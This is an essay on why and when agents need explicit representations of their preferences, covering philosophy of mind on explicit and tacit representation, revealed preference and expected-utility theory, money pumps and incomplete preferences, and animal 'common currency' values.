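# Why and when agents need explicit representations of their preferences

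## Preferences, and what it is to represent them explicitly

A preference is a comparison of two things as better, worse or equal from some agent's point of view. Economists use preferences to predict what people will buy, decision theorists use them to say which choices are rational, and philosophers ask how they relate to value and to reasons. These fields share a notation and some rules but disagree about what a preference consists of. An economist can accept a pattern in what somebody buys as a preference, while a philosopher of mind usually wants something in the buyer's head that explains the pattern. An explicit representation of a preference is, roughly, a part of the agent that stands for the comparison and that the agent can use. An agent can choose quite consistently without such a part, so the claim that it needs one requires an argument.

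### The vocabulary

Suppose a host offers Nadia tea, coffee or water after dinner. She likes tea best and doesn't mind which of the other two she gets. Her *strict preference* for tea over coffee, written tea ≻ coffee, means that she considers tea better. Her *indifference* between coffee and water, written coffee ∼ water, means that she considers them equally good. *Weak preference*, written A ≽ B, means that A is at least as good as B, so it covers both cases. Logicians usually start from the weak relation because the other two can be defined in terms of it. A ≻ B holds when A ≽ B does and B ≽ A does not, while A ∼ B holds when both do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*).

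An *option* is what an agent can choose, and an *outcome* is what may result from choosing it. When the host asks the question, no tea has been made yet. Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues (2023), who design a model of preferences for service robots in *We'll give you what you want*, conclude from a question just like the host's that the choice concerns a hypothetical drinking of tea, not a cup of it. Similarly, merchants may prefer stocking coffee to stocking tea, whatever they drink themselves. In Nadia's case each option leads to exactly one outcome, so "tea" can safely stand for both.

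A preference relation is *complete* if, for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Nadia's is complete over the three drinks, though it doesn't need to be, because someone who knows which option she likes best never has to rank the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some would be filled in exactly one way after a little reflection. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. Still others may be permanent, as when a person cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda.

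*Transitivity* is the rule that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Nadia finds tea at least as good as coffee and coffee at least as good as water, so the rule requires her to find tea at least as good as water. People break this rule easily. Suppose Nadia is given a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. She cannot taste the difference between adjacent cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the thousandth.

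The best-known argument that a rational agent's preferences should be transitive is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She brings A to a dealer and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that her preferences over stamps carry over unchanged to combinations of stamps and money, which a critic can deny. Still, most of decision theory treats transitivity as a condition of rationality.

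If a ranking over a finite set is complete and transitive, numbers can represent it. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that a higher number means more preferred. Nadia's could assign 2 to tea and 1 each to coffee and water. It could also assign 100 to tea and −3 to the others, since only the order matters as long as nothing is uncertain. The numbers don't describe what is in her head. Theorems in decision theory give the conditions under which an observer can assign them from her choices alone.

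### Three readings of one sentence

"She prefers tea to coffee" can make three rather different claims about Nadia.

It may mean that she has a disposition to choose tea when she could have either. Abdel-Keream and colleagues define a preference as its bearer's disposition to tend towards certain choices from a given set of options, and they point out that this definition assumes nothing about how the bearer evaluates the options. *Revealed preference* is a related notion, a ranking that an observer can assign because it fits the agent's choices, without claiming anything about what is inside the agent. The disposition, by contrast, belongs to the agent and also covers choices she hasn't made yet.

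On another reading, the sentence reports a mental state in which she compares tea with coffee and ranks tea higher. This state would explain the disposition, since she takes the tea *because* she prefers it. It would also account for preferences that nobody can act on. People prefer winning a lottery to losing it, although they cannot choose whether they win. Someone who defends the dispositional reading can answer that people would choose to win if they could. That seems right, but it leaves open what in the person makes it true that they would.

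The sentence may instead attribute a judgement, the belief that tea is better than coffee. Such a *betterness judgement* can be true or false, if there are facts about the good. Logicians read A ≻ B as "A is better than B", but the notation doesn't show whether this expresses a liking or a belief. The two can look different, as when a smoker reaches for a cigarette while sincerely judging that it would be better not to. Whether preferences are ultimately judgements of this kind is a separate dispute.

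How we interpret gaps in a ranking also depends on which reading we choose. If a person could fill a gap in only one way on reflection, it is natural to suppose that she already had the preference. If she could fill it in several ways, asking her probably creates part of the preference it seems to reveal.

In the robot model, the human user's preference is a disposition, and the robot has a separate representation of it, a partial order over descriptions of situations. The robot can query this order to find, say, which breakfast the user would want. So one agent can have an explicit record of a second agent's preference even if the second agent has no such record.

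### What makes a representation explicit

Philosophers of mind developed accounts of explicitness for information in general. Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* gives an influential one, which Spitzer (2016) explains and defends in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. Dennett calls a representation explicit when it is a physical item, stored in a system, that has content under some scheme of interpretation and that the system can use. He calls a representation implicit when explicit ones logically imply it. A system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

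Dennett's remaining style is tacit representation, and his example is a pocket calculator. Engineers gave the calculator circuitry that conforms to arithmetic, so it displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, but it has no stored laws of arithmetic to consult. Spitzer adds that a calculator that worked from a lookup table would, by contrast, hold explicit representations, because it would use the table's entries as representations to get its answers.

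Everyday English uses "implicit" for two kinds of preference that are important to distinguish. Suppose Nadia has stored a preference for tea over coffee and indifference between coffee and water. Her preference for tea over water then follows by transitivity. This is an *implied preference*. It depends on stored premises and on some ability to draw the conclusion, so she may lose it if she changes her mind about coffee and water. Now suppose instead that she reaches for the teapot out of years of habit, before she has compared anything. This is an *implicit preference*, which guides choice through the agent's construction or training without a separate internal state that represents it. Because it has no premises, she can't undermine it by giving one up.

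Dennett's definition leaves largely open how easily the system must be able to access what it stores. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, made ease of access central to explicitness. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes his central claim: "Explicitness really concerns how quickly information can be accessed." The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but most readers have to calculate to get the number from the phrase. On Kirsh's account, a symbol carries information explicitly only if the system can easily separate it from other symbols, identify it immediately, and read it in constant time, meaning a time that doesn't grow with the difficulty of the case. Explicitness then depends partly on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five reads the phrase as quickly as the numeral.

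A diary of every drink Nadia has had in ten years contains her preference for tea in some sense, but someone would have to count the entries to find it. A note on the cover saying "tea before coffee" is explicit in Kirsh's sense. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin extended this idea. Clark measured explicitness by how easily and in how many different ways the information can be used, and Clapin by how many processes in the system can access it.

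Steiner thinks that the access view confuses how a system stores information with what the system can do with it. The connections between neurons hold a great deal of knowledge that a brain can readily retrieve, and on the access view all of it is explicit, even while it lies idle. The view also implies that distinct, active states in a sealed-off module, such as one in the visual system, are not explicit if no other process can reach them. He proposes instead that information is explicit when a distinct structure whose function is to carry it is occurring in the system. Such a structure need not have a neat location. The same neurons may take part in several structures, provided that no two contents share exactly the same set of neurons. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) had already sought a middle way, proposing conditions that keep a structural requirement but let explicitness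 come in degrees.

Steiner's complaint has force as an account of what brains store, but the aim here is to find out what an agent can do with a preference. A state that the rest of the agent cannot access has only one use, however distinct it is. It therefore seems best to require both a distinct structure and access to it. Steiner argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for explicit content, so an agent may have an explicit preference that it cannot report. A preference that the agent does put into words or a formal language becomes a *stated preference*.

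### The queen that came out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to an opponent, who could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program amounted to the thought "I should get my queen out early." In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asked what might make the remark true and found several possibilities, all of which an onlooker would describe in the same words.

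The program might have a general rule for adopting the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. In the opening this is regularly the queen, so the running program builds the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN, although no programmer typed it. That goal is explicit, because explicitness depends on the representations a system has while it runs, and reading the source code is a poor way to identify them. Cummins sets the case aside as boring and assumes from then on that the machine never builds such a goal.

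Then the tendency might lie in the order of search. The program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and move on to higher-rated ones only if it finds no acceptable move. Its scoring method, designed for the middle and end of the game, might reward aggression. Few opening moves are aggressive, so few would score well, and the search would keep reaching the queen much too soon.

Alternatively, the tendency might depend partly on the opponents. If the program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre and good players exploit them in similar ways, moving the queen could become the only way to protect the knights. Cummins compares this to directions to his house that consist of left and right turns and a parked car. Nobody could work out the address from the directions alone, because they lead to the house only with the streets as they are and the neighbour's car in its usual spot.

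In the last possibility, which looks the most explicit, a programmer writes the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen." Cummins holds that the machine still doesn't believe it should do so. It executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band "executes" the rule of stretching when pulled. The machine does represent the positions of the pieces, and it can use them as premises in working out a move. The interpreter, the separate program that runs the chess player, reads the instruction from a file, but the chess player itself has no access to it.

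These programs differ in what it takes to stop them from bringing the queen out early. The centre-grabbing program may keep its queen at home without any repair if its opponent leaves the knights alone. Lowering the reward for aggression would help the program with the bad search order, but it would also change how that program plays the endgame. Deleting the written instruction would remove the early queen move and leave the other instructions as they were, but a programmer has to delete it, because the program has no means of reassessing the instruction itself.

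### Three tests and four agents

Together, these accounts suggest three tests for an explicit preference. First, it has a state of its own, as Dennett and Steiner require. Second, several of the agent's own processes can read it, so it can serve, for instance, as a premise in planning as well as a trigger for action. This test comes from Clark and Clapin, and from Cummins's point about the positions of the pieces. Third, the agent can change it without rebuilding the rest. Cummins sets a similar requirement for beliefs, which must be open to assessment in the light of evidence, and it is hard to see how an agent could correct one preference if the same structure carried a hundred others. The written chess instruction shows that the tests are independent, since it is a separate item and easy to remove, but the player cannot read it.

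A female cricket turns towards the song of a male of her own species and walks to him, which is a reflex or something close to one. Her hearing tube transmits the frequency of her species' song especially well, and each burst of song sets off a bout of turning and walking. One might say that she prefers his song to the songs of other species. Spitzer calls this mechanism a tacit representation, while Clark, whose account she discusses, doubts that it contains anything that deserves to be called a representation. Whoever is right, the cricket fails all three tests, because she consults no stored comparison and her preference cannot be changed without changing the machinery with which she hears and steers.

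The next agent uses a table of responses, with one entry for every menu it might face. Nadia's three drinks make four menus with at least two items, and ten drinks would make 1,013. The entries are explicit representations by Spitzer's standard, but each one represents what to do, and none represents tea as better than coffee. Cummins describes the same difference in people who repair appliances. The expert follows a rule to check whether an appliance is plugged in if it won't start. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out from this that they should check the plug. The expert is quicker, but knowing what to do isn't the same as knowing the fact that makes it sensible.

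The table also does badly when tastes change. Suppose the agent ranks its ten drinks from best to worst and the top two trade places. Each of the 256 menus that contain both now needs a new answer. A table restricted to pairs is harder to classify, because an entry such as "tea or coffee: tea" looks very like a stored comparison. I suggest, in the spirit of Clark and Clapin, that whether it is one depends on whether any process other than choosing ever reads the entry.

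The third agent stores a number for each drink, 2 for tea and 1 each for coffee and water, and takes whichever drink has the highest number. Each number is an *encoded value*, an internal quantity that stands for how good something is and helps to select an action. The agent stores no separate item for its preference for tea over coffee, but reading and comparing two numbers takes little computation, so by Kirsh's measure the preference is close to explicit. It is also easy to change. If the agent raises coffee to 3, coffee moves above tea. Coffee also moves above water, which it used to equal. However the preferences are stored, an agent that starts to prefer coffee to tea and keeps its preferences transitive must also change how it ranks water against coffee or tea.

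Whether several processes can read the values depends on the agent's design. If only the mechanism that picks the drink can read them, the agent fails that test, however neatly it stores them. Scoring each option with a single number has a further limit. An agent that scores the pyramids and the panda this way cannot leave open how they compare, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal.

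Finally, Nadia herself can say that she prefers tea to coffee because coffee keeps her awake. She can use the same comparison to answer the host, write a shopping list and plan an early night. If she learns that the coffee is decaffeinated, she can reconsider coffee and leave her other tastes as they are. Knowing her reason helps her recognise which new information should change her mind. Scores of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee don't record why tea ranked higher. Her words are good evidence that she has an explicit preference, but they don't prove that it causes her choice, since people sometimes say they prefer one drink and pour another.

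The table, the stored values and Nadia could produce the same drink choices all evening. Differences appear when an agent also has to reason from its preferences, revise them, explain a choice, coordinate with others or with its later self, or settle a matter jointly. Which of these tasks, including choosing, call for an explicit preference, and which can an agent manage with an encoded value or a mere disposition? Where an explicit preference helps, is the task impossible without one, or only slower, more resource-intensive and easier to get wrong?

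## Preferences that are only a pattern in an agent's choices

Suppose a household robot is told to bring its owner a drink. It looks for tea first and brings that if it finds any. Otherwise it looks for coffee, and if there is none, it brings water. The robot never compares two drinks, and no part of it represents tea as better than coffee. Yet anyone who watched it for a week could say that it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and predict what it would bring from any kitchen. If this ranking already predicts every choice, what would storing it inside the robot add?

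### Reading a ranking off choices

The economist Paul Samuelson gave this view its classic form in 1938. He wanted a theory of what consumers buy that didn't rely on an unobservable quantity of satisfaction. In his theory, an agent reveals a preference for x over y by taking x when y was available. The theory also requires that an agent who reveals a preference for x over y never reveals one for y over x, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson applied it to baskets of goods, where "available" means affordable at the day's prices, but the same idea applies to simpler choices, such as picking a drink from a menu.

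| Menu | The robot takes | Bruno takes | Carla takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | tea | tea |
| coffee, water | coffee | coffee | coffee |
| tea, water | tea | tea | water |
| tea, coffee, water | tea | coffee | not yet offered |

The robot satisfies the condition. Bruno breaks it, because he sometimes takes tea when he could have coffee and sometimes the reverse. Carla hasn't broken it yet, because she has faced each pair only once, but her choices form a circle, so no ranking fits them. Whatever she takes from the full menu will contradict one of her earlier choices. An observer relying on this condition would miss the problem without seeing her choose from that menu, so in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of choices, which rules out circles of any length. If an observer knows what an agent takes from every possible menu, and those choices satisfy the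 original condition, exactly one strict ranking fits them.

Indifference is harder to observe. If Nadia takes coffee over water on Monday and water over coffee on Tuesday, she may be indifferent, she may have changed her mind, or she may be choosing as inconsistently as Bruno.

### From a ranking to a scale

So far every option has led to a known outcome. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, treats this as choice under certainty and separates it from choice under risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, and under uncertainty, where it doesn't. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with risk in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences over gambles. These must be complete and transitive, just like a ranking of drinks, and must also satisfy two further axioms:

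- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, an observer can assign a utility u to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The observer calculates a gamble's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

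Suppose Nadia has a free week and prefers the mountains to the seaside and the seaside to home. An observer offers her a choice between the seaside for certain and a gamble that sends her to the mountains if she wins and leaves her at home if she loses. When the chance of winning is 80 per cent, she takes the gamble, and when it is 60 per cent, she takes the seaside. At 70 per cent she is indifferent. If the mountains have a utility of 1 and home has a utility of 0, the seaside must have a utility of 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility at that point is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

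The observer can use that number to predict choices they haven't seen. Suppose Nadia must choose between a 60 per cent chance of the seaside, with home otherwise, and a coin toss between the mountains and home. By independence, the observer can replace the seaside in the first offer with the gamble Nadia finds equally good, a 0.7 chance of the mountains with home otherwise. The first offer then amounts to a 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 chance of the mountains. The coin toss gives her a 0.5 chance, so she should take it. The proof of the theorem uses the same method, turning each gamble into a single chance of the best outcome with the worst outcome otherwise.

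The theorem doesn't fix the zero or the unit of the scale, so the observer could just as well assign 20 to home, 76 to the seaside and 100 to the mountains. The 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that Nadia enjoys the seaside 70 per cent as much as the mountains.

In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that the probabilities need not be given in advance. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) describes an action in his framework as a long list that gives an outcome for each way the world might be. Nadia might prefer winning a prize if it rains on Saturday to winning the same prize if a coin lands heads. The observer then infers that she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Comparing rain with events of other probabilities narrows down the probability she gives it. Under Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, an agent choosing between two actions should ignore any circumstances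 in which they have the same outcome. If Nadia's preferences over all such lists satisfy his axioms, she ranks actions by expected utility for exactly one probability function and one utility function, apart from the choice of the utility function's zero and unit. The observer seems to have recovered both what she believes and what she values from her preferences alone.

### From "behaves as if" to "has"

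Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this confuses a representation with the thing represented. One could represent a cash machine as a tireless human teller, but it would still be a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences, understood as dispositions to act, unchanged. He now very much wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain plan would do it, yet he keeps choosing the plan that protects her. An observer who applies the theorem will assign him exactly the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow. Perhaps such a mind is impossible, but that is an additional claim about how minds work, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

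The philosopher Lyle Zynda had raised a related difficulty. The theorems yield a unique probability function only if we assume that the agent combines probabilities and utilities by taking an expectation. With a different rule of combination, the same choices fit different functions. Zynda was concerned with degrees of belief, but the point applies to utilities too. Suppose we score the mountains 10, home 1 and the seaside about 5, and value a gamble by raising each score to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. Nadia's 70 per cent gamble comes to 10^0.7 × 1^0.3, or about 5, which again matches the seaside. This rule ranks every gamble just as expected utility does, because the old utilities are the logarithms of the new scores. Yet the seaside lies well over halfway from home to the mountains on the old scale, and less than halfway on the new one. We could not learn from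 Nadia's choices which scale, if either, is in her head.

Zynda concluded that only the features common to all the fitting representations are real. It would then be a fact that Nadia thinks rain more likely than snow, but there would be no fact about how much more likely she thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much. Anyone would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but would take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being the alien. Presumably the first choice is faster partly because the difference in confidence is larger. If so, a list of an agent's final choices omits some facts about its internal state, and measuring how long it takes to choose can reveal some of them.

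A defender of the theorems could add the premise that the functions describe what the agent believes and wants. Meacham and Weisberg object to three readings of this premise. If it is a claim about actual people, the evidence is against it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four, so the independence axiom forbids the switch. Many shoppers will also cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to save the same $10 on a computer. If the premise covers only ideally consistent agents, nobody has any evidence about what goes on inside them. If it is true by definition, anyone who has utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so advising people to do so is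 empty.

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that a probability function built from an agent's preferences need not match the agent's degrees of belief. He would rather start with those degrees of belief and derive from them what the agent should prefer.

None of this refutes somebody who uses the ranking only to predict choices. Meacham and Weisberg object to the further step of drawing conclusions about the agent's mind from it. But somebody who only predicts can't use utility to explain why Nadia chose the seaside, because the seaside got its utility from her choices.

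### What a choice reveals depends on what the agent believes

Even the modest position depends on facts about the agent's mind. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. He borrows an example from Francesco Guala, in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, but Tony would rather be at Vesuvio and wrongly believes that it is closed. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour alone will be wrong about Tony. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) gives a political example. A person who joins a riot against the government trivially prefers rioting to not rioting, but he may have no wish for a new government and simply think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

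People also have preferences about things they can't choose, such as winning a lottery, and Hausman points out that economists rely on such preferences. To predict how somebody will vote, they need to know which candidate she wants to win, even though she can't choose the winner herself. Game theory assigns each player utilities over outcomes that depend partly on what the other players do. If preferences were only choices, a player would have no preference between two outcomes when only an opponent can choose between them.

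Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter, but uses them to describe the options as the agent understands them. Tony then chose from a set of options that didn't include Vesuvio, so he never passed up the restaurant he likes better. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism", since it refers to the agent's mind to say what the options are, while a preference remains a fact about what the agent does or would choose. Hausman replies that nobody can then see from their behaviour that Tony and Vincent made different choices. He adds that what an agent would choose if it believed it faced certain options is a disposition that depends on a belief, which he already considers a mental preference.

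To explain Tony's choice, we need to know which options he believes he has. Similarly, the robot must detect whether there is tea in the cupboard, and if its camera fails, it will bring its owner coffee even if the cupboard is full of tea. So an agent that chooses probably needs some representation of what is available, but neither case shows that it also needs to represent which available option is better.

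If we can redescribe options without limit, the consistency condition also rules nothing out. Bruno looked inconsistent because he took coffee from the full menu, but we could call him consistent by treating "coffee when water is also on offer" as a different option from plain coffee. Enough distinctions of this kind would make anyone consistent, including Carla. Some distinctions are obviously fair, such as separating bread with butter from bread without it when someone prefers bread to cereal only if there is butter. But these distinctions seem fair because they matter to the agent, and that is a fact about its mind.

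### Behaviourists and mentalists

The wider dispute is about what economists are describing when they write down a preference. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs in a social science only redescribe behaviour. They defend mentalism, the view that these states are as real as the unobservable things in physics, such as electrons, which physicists infer from their effects without equating them with those effects. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, by contrast, have argued for a "mindless economics" that leaves psychology to psychologists. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, is struck by how long revealed preference has survived its critics, and notes that some philosophers have recently defended it.

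*A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) responds to the charge that revealed preference can't explain anything. If "she prefers tea" means only that she chooses tea, then it can't explain why she chose tea, and a summary of her choices can't cause one of them either. Vredenburgh replies that both complaints depend on a view of explanation that a revealed preference theorist should reject. On the unificationist view, we explain many facts by showing that they fit a few patterns. One ranking of ten drinks, for example, covers the choices from all 1,013 menus of two or more. This is a good answer as long as the pattern holds, but to know when it will break, one has to know what produces it. The chess programs that Cummins described all brought the queen out early, but each did so for a different reason and needed a different repair.

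Samir Okasha (2016) thought the right interpretation depends on the purpose. He favoured the mentalist interpretation for describing and explaining what people do, but held that the behaviourist one is indispensable when decision theory is used to work out what people ought to do. That fits the distinction between acting as if one has a utility function and actually having one, because the axioms constrain only preferences. The theorems alone don't require anyone to keep a particular set of numbers in mind and calculate with them. Meacham and Weisberg would reply that the theorems then contribute little, because advice to act *as if* one maximised expected utility amounts to advice to obey the axioms.

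Guala proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have different causal bases in different agents, so a committee, an animal and a robot can all have preferences. Hausman has accepted Guala's criticism of his mentalist account and now limits that account to human beings.

In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) suggests first describing the options in whatever detail best captures the choices, and only then asking which mental states explain the pattern. She expects these states usually to concern particular aspects of an option, as when Nadia avoids coffee because it keeps her awake. If Thoma is right, even an agent with a rich mental life may have no mental state that corresponds to the ranking in the economist's model, which would instead summarize many smaller likes and worries. This seems to me the strongest form of the case against a general need for explicit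 preferences, because it doesn't require denying that agents have rich mental lives.

### Money pumps and missing preferences

The money pump costs the stamp collector 30 cents a round, which illustrates a practical reason for an agent's choices to be coherent. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, questioned whether an agent that nobody can exploit must behave as if it had a utility function. In an argument about subagents, he considered agents whose preferences have gaps.

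Suppose a committee of two orders one pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and the committee accepts a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses. It will trade a plain pizza for a pepperoni or a mushroom one, but it won't trade either of those for the other. No series of swaps can bring it back to its first pizza with less money, because every swap it accepts makes some member better off and none worse off. Yet no single utility function fits its choices. Since it refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, the function would have to rate the two equally. An agent that rated them equally would give up pepperoni for mushroom plus a penny, but the committee refuses because the member who likes pepperoni would lose.

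The agent protects itself by keeping what it has when it has no preference. An agent with the same gap that swapped freely in such cases could trade a mushroom pizza with a free drink for a pepperoni pizza, and then trade that for a mushroom pizza with no drink. It would have lost the drink without ever accepting something it considered worse than what it held at the time.

Critics asked what the committee would do if it had no pizza and had to pick one of the two. Its preferences don't settle this, so the result must depend on something else, such as habit or which pizza came first. Wentworth compared the agent to a market. Traders with different tastes can divide the gains from the same outside offer in several ways, and the division affects which trades the market will accept later. An observer who sees only the market's total holdings can't tell how the gains were divided, and so misses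 part of the state that its choices depend on.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Suppose the committee doesn't know which of two swaps it will face. One makes the pepperoni lover better off by 3 and the mushroom lover worse off by 1, and the other does the reverse. If the swaps are equally likely and each member vetoes the one that hurts them, neither gains anything. If they bind themselves in advance to accept either swap, each can expect to gain 1. A committee that makes enough bargains like this starts to trade as though it had a single utility function. This puts pressure on agents to fill the gaps in their preferences, at least when their parts can make binding agreements. The pressure is weaker than that from a money pump, because a committee that keeps its vetoes misses gains but can't be led into a sure loss.

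As before, the representation may not match how the agent actually works. An agent that refuses to swap mushroom for pepperoni behaves *as if* two members each had a veto. It may contain two competing systems, or it may just follow a rule to keep what it has when unsure.

### What coherence asks of an agent's insides

Coherence is a relation between choices, and many different internal mechanisms can make an agent's choices fit together. The robot's choices fit together because of the order in which it searches the kitchen. The stubborn committee needs to know what it currently has, but it can find that out by looking at the pizza on the table.

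Hausman thinks much larger rankings would require more. A person whose preferences were complete and transitive over everything that matters to her would somehow have to have weighed an enormous number of competing considerations. He grants that a "remarkably finely tuned gut" could in principle do this, but doesn't find that plausible. He treats full coherence as an idealisation that no actual person reaches. His argument supports the view that an agent's many choices have some common source. That source could be a stored number for each outcome or a way of working out values when they are needed. Neither has to include a separate state for each comparison.

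The requirement changes when an agent has to keep its own choices consistent. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, quote Savage, who said he would use his axioms mainly "to police my own decision for consistency". The robot can't do this. If somebody scrambled its search order so that it chose like Carla, it would go on fetching drinks until an engineer noticed. Carla could notice the problem and fix it herself, but only if she can consider her three choices together, see that they form a circle and decide which one to give up. She might do this by remembering what she drank, without introspecting on her preferences. She would then be inferring her ranking from her behaviour, as Samuelson's observer does. Once she had written the ranking down and begun to choose by it, she would have an explicit preference that she lacked before.

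## When choosing well calls for values represented inside the agent

A giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other sea slugs and their eggs. It doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them, which an observer could record as a preference for offspring over food. The philosopher David Spurrett (2014) explains in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* that the slug releases a hormone during laying that inhibits the movement of its mouth. This keeps the slug from eating its eggs without anything inside it assigning them a low value as food.

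The restraint is useful as well as consistent, since slugs that ate their own eggs would leave fewer descendants. So an agent can sometimes choose *well* without an encoded value, at least where one response is nearly always right. Many choices are more complicated. A thirsty animal at a waterhole may also be hungry, tired and in danger, and what it should do depends on the degree of each. Would it benefit from an internal quantity that represents how good each action would be?

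### Drives in a fixed order

Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that most animals gain little from representing the values of outcomes. He starts with beliefs, and thinks that states resembling them evolved because single cues work badly where other creatures exploit them. A cockroach can rely on one cue, running when hairs on its head register a puff of air, because the puff often comes from a striking predator. But fireflies find mates by their flashes, and some predators copy the flashes to lure them. A reed warbler has to tell its own eggs from a cuckoo's, so it does better if it combines several cues, such as the size and colour of an egg and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest.

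Sterelny doesn't think that motivation evolved in the same way. All the parts of an animal depend on the same reproduction, so a part rarely gains by sending false signals to the others, and natural selection tends to make the signals of bodily needs clearer. A drive such as thirst detects a departure from the body's normal state and pushes the animal to correct it. When two drives conflict, a built-in ranking can determine which one the animal acts on. In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) reports that Sterelny asks what an animal could gain by acting on preferences about drinks instead of sensations of thirst.

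Sterelny uses "preference" to mean a representation of a goal that an animal can plan with, and he credits preferences to humans and perhaps a few other species. He grants that they help an animal that has many behaviours or changing needs. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that such preferences are sharply distinct from drives. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark, and for a while it will learn new behaviour for that reward alone. Many birds and mammals learn this way. If drives can attach to landmarks, these animals are motivated by more than a short list of bodily needs.

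### Spurrett's case for encoded values

Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, uses "preference" in a more modest sense, for a state that represents the expected value of an action or a situation. Such a state needn't be conscious or play any part in deliberation, so it is close to what the earlier sections called an encoded value. The simple form of his claim is that these states enable an animal to select actions efficiently, achieving more of its goals while using fewer resources. His two premises are that efficient selection is often hard and that encoded values are a workable way to deal with the difficulty.

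Choosing well is hard partly because needs and actions don't match one to one. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Eating usually supplies some water as well as energy, and a trip to a waterhole uses energy and time and may get the animal killed by a predator. An animal could therefore know its exact level of every need and still not know what to do.

Spurrett also denies that bodily signals are as clear as Sterelny's argument requires. An animal has to interpret its own signals even when nobody is deceiving it. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. The response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. Cold receptors outnumber warm receptors by about eight to one on the human nose and four to one on the cheeks, so the brain has to combine many readings to tell whether the body is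 cold.

The second premise is that encoded values would help the animal choose. If thirst raises the value of every action that leads to water, and the sight of a predator raises the value of every defensive action, the animal can take the action with the highest value. Spurrett argues that the unit of value has to be more abstract than calories or any other single resource. An animal is sometimes short of calories, sometimes of water and sometimes of time, so it needs a scale for comparing them. Scientists who study choice often call this scale a *common currency*.

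He claims only that encoded values *could* do the job. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover made a stronger claim about rats that chose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats find rewarding. The rats took account of the reward they would have to give up, and they valued the two rewards together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover inferred that orderly choice requires competing rewards to be "represented on a single, common dimension". That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorems about utility, though an internal scale may still be the best available explanation of the rats' choices.

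Critics of internal representation argue that agents can choose well without it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots out of layers of simple controllers, some of which could override others, and held that a robot can use the world itself as its best representation of the world. The sea slug's hormone is the same kind of override. Spurrett replies that an animal can see where the fruit is by looking at a tree, but not how much it needs the fruit.

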